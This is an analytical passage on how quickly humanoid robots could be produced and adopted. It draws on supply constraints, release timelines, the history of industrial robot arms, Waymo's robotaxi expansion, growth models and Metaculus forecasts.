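Raw materials seem unlikely to stop growth early on. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder allows for worse ores by assuming that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc need two to three times as much equipment, and finds that this hardly changes the growth rate. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

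If each robot carried a 2 kWh battery, making a billion robots a year would take 2 billion kWh of batteries, about as much as the world's factories already make in a year. Doubling battery output would be a huge job. In the forum discussion of his article, Todd mentioned a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, but that looks too high.

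Shortages of particular parts are a bigger danger, and Binder's method can miss them. It treats machinery as a few broad industries, so it can't show a shortage of small, precise gears when gears in general are plentiful. A reader raised the same problem about advanced computer chips, and Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

Binder expects regulation to delay an expansion but not prevent it. If one country bans the robots, another can build them and grow rich, and rivals will fear falling behind. This argument holds only if the permissive country has the suppliers it needs. China processes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to McKinsey, and a small country could not replace that capacity quickly. A Chinese decision to restrict robots or their parts would slow world production far more than the American import ban does. Strict safety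 rules elsewhere would mostly affect where the robots went, since China already buys most of them.

Todd guesses that superhuman AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. How much it would really help depends on how much of the work it could speed up. A reader in the forum discussion *The Industrial Explosion* complained that Forethought had ignored Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

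1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose that design, planning and fault-finding make up half of an eight-month factory project, and that AI does them ten times faster. The project would still take 4.4 months, making it 1.8 times faster overall. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of it, including construction, the delivery of machine tools and the months of testing that show whether a gear wears out.

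## What release dates say about how fast robots spread

Factories and suppliers limit how many robots the world could build, but people who expect capable robots to spread quickly often point to the short time between releases. The table gives the main dates for the robots described earlier.

| Robot | First prototype | First pilot | First paid use | Volume production | Prototype to pilot | Pilot to paid use |
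|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda's humanoids | 1986 (legs only) | None | None | None | – | – |
| Atlas | 2013 (electric version: April 2024) | Autumn 2025 | Planned for 2028 | Planned for 2028 or later | 12 years (electric version: 18 months) | Over 2 years, if on time |
| Digit | Company founded in 2015 | Late 2023 | June 2024 | Not yet | About 8 years from founding | Under a year |
| Optimus | September 2022 | June 2024, in Tesla's own factories | Expected around the end of 2027 | Started October 2026, rate unknown | Under 2 years | About 3.5 years, if on time |
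| Figure's robots | 2022–2023 | 2024, at BMW | Not disclosed | 2026 | 1–2 years | Unknown |
| Unitree's humanoids | August 2023 | Early 2026, in its own factory | 2023 | 2025 | About 2.5 years | Sold before the pilot |
| NEO | By October 2025 | 2026, in 1X's own home tests | No delivery announced | Began April 2026, output unknown | – | – |

The June 2024 date for Optimus comes from a reader's comment on *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The reader recalled Tesla's statement that it had put two robots in its factories. Fortune wrote in March 2026 that Optimus was logging "paid hours" there, but Tesla was both the supplier and the customer.

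### Which steps became faster

In three decades, Honda's humanoids reached neither a pilot nor volume production. Later companies moved from prototype to these stages much faster. Agility put a robot in a customer's warehouse about eight years after its founding, and Figure put one in a car plant about two years after its own. Unitree was making thousands of humanoids a year within about two years of showing its first, and AGIBOT shipped its 5,000th robot about three years after it started.

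The newcomers could use a lot of technology that Honda and Boston Dynamics had to develop themselves, such as light electric actuators and walking controllers trained in simulation. Unitree could also draw on its experience building robot dogs.

The time from pilot to paid work has not become shorter, so these dates give no sign that customers are deciding faster. Digit, one of the older projects, was the fastest at less than a year, perhaps because its job was easier than the others'. BMW was still testing Figure's robots two years after its first trial, and the intervals for Atlas and Optimus depend on plans that could slip.

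Seven robots are a small sample, and companies that gave up before they had a pilot are missing from it.

### From quick releases to quick spread

Four premises connect quick releases to quick spread:

- A release means that the robot is useful.
- The intervals between stages will keep shrinking.
- One software update improves every robot already sold.
- Buyers follow once robots are useful.

A humanoid robot's commercial release seems to be weak evidence that the robot is useful. Fortune reported that Bank of America had counted 150 commercial launches of humanoids by January 2026. Makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, or roughly a hundred per launch, and only about 2,000 of them went into real-world use.

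A company can also keep releasing robots that few customers have a use for if investors fund it. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* describes how State of AI had expected investment to trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers needed. Funding instead roughly doubled in 2025 because investors were betting that foundation models would eventually make the robots useful. A release still shows that a company can build the body, and it gives outside researchers a machine to write software for.

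The intervals that have shrunk are mostly ones that engineers control. Rare failures still have to be found, and finding them takes longer as a robot improves. Lee recalled that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take (Cotra and Lee). Figure's robot averaged 240 cycles a shift at BMW. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 100 cycles appears two or three times a shift, while one that occurs once in 10,000 appears about every 42 shifts. Engineers may therefore wait two months to see the rarer fault once and another two to find out whether they have fixed it. More robots would shorten the wait, but a company has to put them to work first.

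Other delays depend on people outside the company. The safety standard for balancing robots may not be finished until mid-2028, and suppliers want predictable orders before they expand. In ChinaTalk's *Humanoid Robots: The Long Road Ahead*, an anonymous engineer who works on humanoids guessed that robots able to do tens or hundreds of tasks in warehouses and factories were two to three years away in research, but five to seven years from being common. New models will probably keep appearing about once a year, but that pace is a poor guide to how long a working robot will take to become common.

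### Could an update make old robots useful?

Capable robots could spread faster than factories can build them, mainly through software updates that each improve every robot already sold. There is some evidence that updates can do this. The H1 ran three times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, and Figure taught a robot to see and climb stairs without changing its hardware.

Makers will probably have shipped about 70,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 combined. If ideal software arrived tomorrow, many of these robots would still lack something the software needs.

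| What an old robot may lack | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Size and strength | Only 1,300 of the 5,200 AGIBOT robots that IDC counted in 2025 were full-size | Lighter work |
| Suitable hands | Physical Intelligence's gripper did not fit inside a shirt sleeve | A new hand, if the wrist and wiring accept it |
| Sensors | Helix 02 uses palm cameras, which Figure 02 did not have | A new hand or extra cameras |
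| Computing power | Tesla's next chip should be about ten times as powerful as its current one | A new computer, or a connection to a data centre |
| Durability | Musk says touch sensors can break after a few thousand cycles | Spare parts, if the maker still produces them |
| A safe way to stop near people | Digit 5 has a separate safety controller, while Digit 4 has worked behind barriers | Keeping the barriers |

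A rough guess shows how quickly these problems add up. Suppose a quarter of the 70,000 robots are full-size, half of those have good enough hands and sensors, and 70% of those still work:

70,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 6,100 robots

Makers were shipping about 64,000 robots a year in the third quarter of 2026, so they could replace those 6,100 in five weeks. The first share is based on the assumption that AGIBOT was typical, and the others are guesses. But even if all 70,000 robots became useful, there would be only one for every 70 or so industrial robots in factories.

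Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people changed the things around them, for instance by fitting machines with bigger knobs. A warehouse with a hundred robots could make these changes, but a family with one robot is unlikely to. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test suggests that a company may need less new data for each older robot body than it once did.

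Old robots also need support, and Figure abandoned Figure 02 about two years after its launch. The American import ban still allows security and compatibility updates for foreign robots already on sale, but it is unclear whether it would allow an update that teaches a G1 to stack shelves.

The premise holds best for robots that are recent, full-size and built with parts that technicians can swap. Atlas, with its replaceable limbs, comes closest, but very few exist. An update could improve thousands of G1s in laboratories without doing much for the economy, because their owners did not buy them for work and may not want to sell them.

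### Will buyers follow?

A robot can be useful and still not be worth buying. In the earlier example, a Digit 5 working at three quarters of a person's speed would take about seven years to pay for itself, which is longer than Agility expects it to last. Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. Lee argues that for most tasks, a cheaper, sturdier robot can already do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts next to it.

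Pilots are weak evidence of demand. ChinaTalk's engineer said the early partnerships with BMW, Mercedes and Amazon were easy to arrange and carried very little risk for the larger company. Chief executives of humanoid companies had told the engineer that they had no trouble finding hundreds of interested firms. A manufacturer needs a much better reason to buy two hundred robots than to try two out of curiosity. Repeat business, such as GXO's plan for two more sites, is stronger evidence.

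Buyers would probably want a robot that paid for itself in a year or two, but it is unclear how quickly they would adopt it. Industrial robot arms had a payback time that short more than 20 years ago.

### Robot arms since 1961

The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, seven years after its inventor, George Devol, applied for the patent. The United States had about 200 industrial robots in 1970 and nearly 4,000 in 1980, according to Autodesk's *The history of industrial robots, from single taskmaster to self-teacher*. *The robotics industry world-wide* (2002) puts the world total around 2000 at 750,000. IFR (2020) counted 2.7 million, and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the total for 2025 at five million.

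| Year | Industrial robots in use | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | About 200 (United States) | – |
| 1980 | Nearly 4,000 (United States) | 2.3 years |
| Around 2000 | 750,000 (world) | – |
| 2019 | 2.7 million (world) | About 10 years |
| 2025 | 5 million (world) | About 7 years |

Robot arms were already a good investment in the slowest of these periods. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001) reported that a robot cost one-fifth as much in 1999 as in 1990 and paid for itself in one to two years. The number in use still took about ten years to double. A short payback time applies only to jobs that suit the robot, and a firm has to find those jobs, rearrange the production line and hire people who can program the machine.

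Capable humanoids will probably spread faster than this history suggests. Gasparetto and Scalera write that the first generation of robot arms, up to 1967, did not communicate with their surroundings. Most industrial robots still follow scripted or remotely controlled routines, according to Epoch AI, so a new job usually means new programming. A capable humanoid would by definition avoid most of that work and could do many more jobs from the start. The history is a better guide to Digit, which mostly does one job at a site arranged to suit it.

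IFR forecasts that installations of industrial arms will grow steadily, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. But if software like Physical Intelligence's became reliable, some of the 5 million industrial robots might benefit from it before humanoids did. They are strong and durable, and their owners already want to use them. Most would need cameras and new controllers, though, and an arm bolted to the floor can only do work within its reach.

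### Robotaxis, city by city

Robotaxis are a better test of how fast working software spreads, because carmakers already knew how to build the cars. Waymo had test cars on public roads in 2009. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. They doubled about every six and a half months, which is close to the recent pace of humanoid shipments.

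Waymo's total was still small. Uber provided more than a million rides an hour, so it matched Waymo's weekly total in half an hour.

Waymo also had to expand one place at a time. It served ten American cities in March 2026, seven of which it had added in the previous year. By September it had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa and reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its service in some cities was still small. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver, according to Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). San Francisco and Los Angeles together had more than half of the fleet.

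Even there, Waymo was still expanding its service area. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added this coverage within a week in late October, across five areas including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but that its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. A humanoid fleet could also be underused if its robots spend much of the day charging or waiting for parts.

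Humanoids could spread faster than Waymo's robotaxis in some places. Waymo needs regulators' approval wherever it goes because its cars share the road with the public, but a factory owner can put a humanoid behind a barrier without asking the city. Waymo also runs its own cars, while thousands of firms could buy humanoids at the same time and pay for the installation themselves.

Other differences could make humanoids spread more slowly than robotaxis. A taxi ride is much the same in Dallas as in Denver, and the passenger doesn't have to change anything to take one. Factories differ in their parts, layouts and safety rules, and each has to decide who does what once the robot arrives. Homes differ even more. So the spread of robotaxis seems a reasonable guide to the first years of a capable humanoid in homes, but humanoids may spread faster than that in warehouses.

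### From 200,000 a year to 10 million in use

Suppose makers are producing humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière assume, and that output then keeps doubling at a steady pace. The number in use after t years is:

B(t) = B₀ + R × T / ln 2 × (2^(t/T) − 1)

R is the starting rate of 200,000 robots a year, and T is the doubling time in years. B₀ is the number in use at the end of 2027, also about 200,000, assuming 16,000 from 2025, 54,000 from 2026 and roughly 130,000 from 2027. If the rate doubles every year, the total reaches 10 million after 5.1 years, when 2^t is about 35.

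| Output doubles every | 10 million in use | Yearly output by then | 10 million in use if each robot lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | January 2031 | 13.8 million | February 2031 |
| 12 months | February 2033 | 7 million | July 2033 |
| 24 months | May 2036 | 3.6 million | March 2038 |

Durability matters more when output grows slowly. If output doubles every six months, most robots in use are nearly new, so a two-year lifespan delays their spread by only a few weeks. If output doubles every two years, the same lifespan delays it by almost two years.

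If output doubled every six months, it would exceed the 5 to 10 million robots a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. Doubling every year would bring it to 1.6 million a year by then, which they think the world could clearly manage. Bank of America's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply a similar growth rate. Doubling every 24 months is slightly faster than the growth of American robot arms in the 1970s, so it is not a pessimistic assumption by historical standards.

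These dates are for all robots in use, capable or not. Suppose output doubles yearly and software that makes humanoids capable arrives at the end of 2029, when about 1.07 million are in use. If all of them can run it, the world gets a million capable robots almost at once. If none can, factories need about 11 months to build that many new ones. But this delays reaching 10 million capable robots in use by less than two months, because nearly all of those would be built after the software arrives anyway.

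So robots sold early could matter a lot in the first year but very little in the next three. They would also exist only if people kept buying more than half a million a year before the robots could do much work. Laboratories, theme parks and data-collection centres bought most of the robots in 2026, and they seem unlikely to buy ten times as many.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus combines forecasts from members of the public. Some of the combined forecasts below are more than a year old, and the forecasters have changed between them.

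| Question | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast found |
|---|---|---|
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 42% (October 2025) | 74% (July 2026) |
| Will Tesla make 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028? | 10% (June 2025) | 33% (late October 2025) |
| How many humanoids will makers sell for household tasks before 2031? | 4.7 million (November 2024) | 3.5 million (October 2025) |
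| When will robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | – | August 2030 (June 2026) |
| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | – | August 2032 (December 2026) |
| When will someone develop a reliable, general household robot? | – | August 2032 (autumn 2025) |

The forecast for a cheap robot that learns from video changed the most. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 74% in July 2026, up from 41.9% in October 2025. The robot must cost less than $20,000, which Unitree's humanoids already do, while NEO, at exactly $20,000, would narrowly miss. The rise is therefore mostly about software, and forecasters listed π0.7 among their reasons. A robot could meet the criteria even if it learned tasks badly and few people bought it.

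The probability on the Tesla question rose 15 points in a week to 33%. Forecasters had always been divided, with one giving 99.9% in July 2024 and another giving 1% two months later. The 33% looks low now that the Fremont line is running, since about 17 robots a week from November 2026 would be enough. However, the robots must also work without direct human control, which Tesla has not yet shown in public.

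The household forecast fell from 4.7 million to 3.5 million, though the two figures come from separate questions with the same wording, each answered by only about 20 forecasters. Even the lower figure looks too high. If output doubled every nine months from the end of 2027, the world would have about 3.5 million humanoids of every kind by the end of 2030, and all of them would have to be in homes to match the forecast.

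The dates for particular skills also come from few forecasters, 19 for the computer and 16 for the house. The range for the household robot was April 2029 to June 2038. Another forecast on the same page gave July 2041 as the date when the first robot that can safely change a baby's nappy without help will go on sale.
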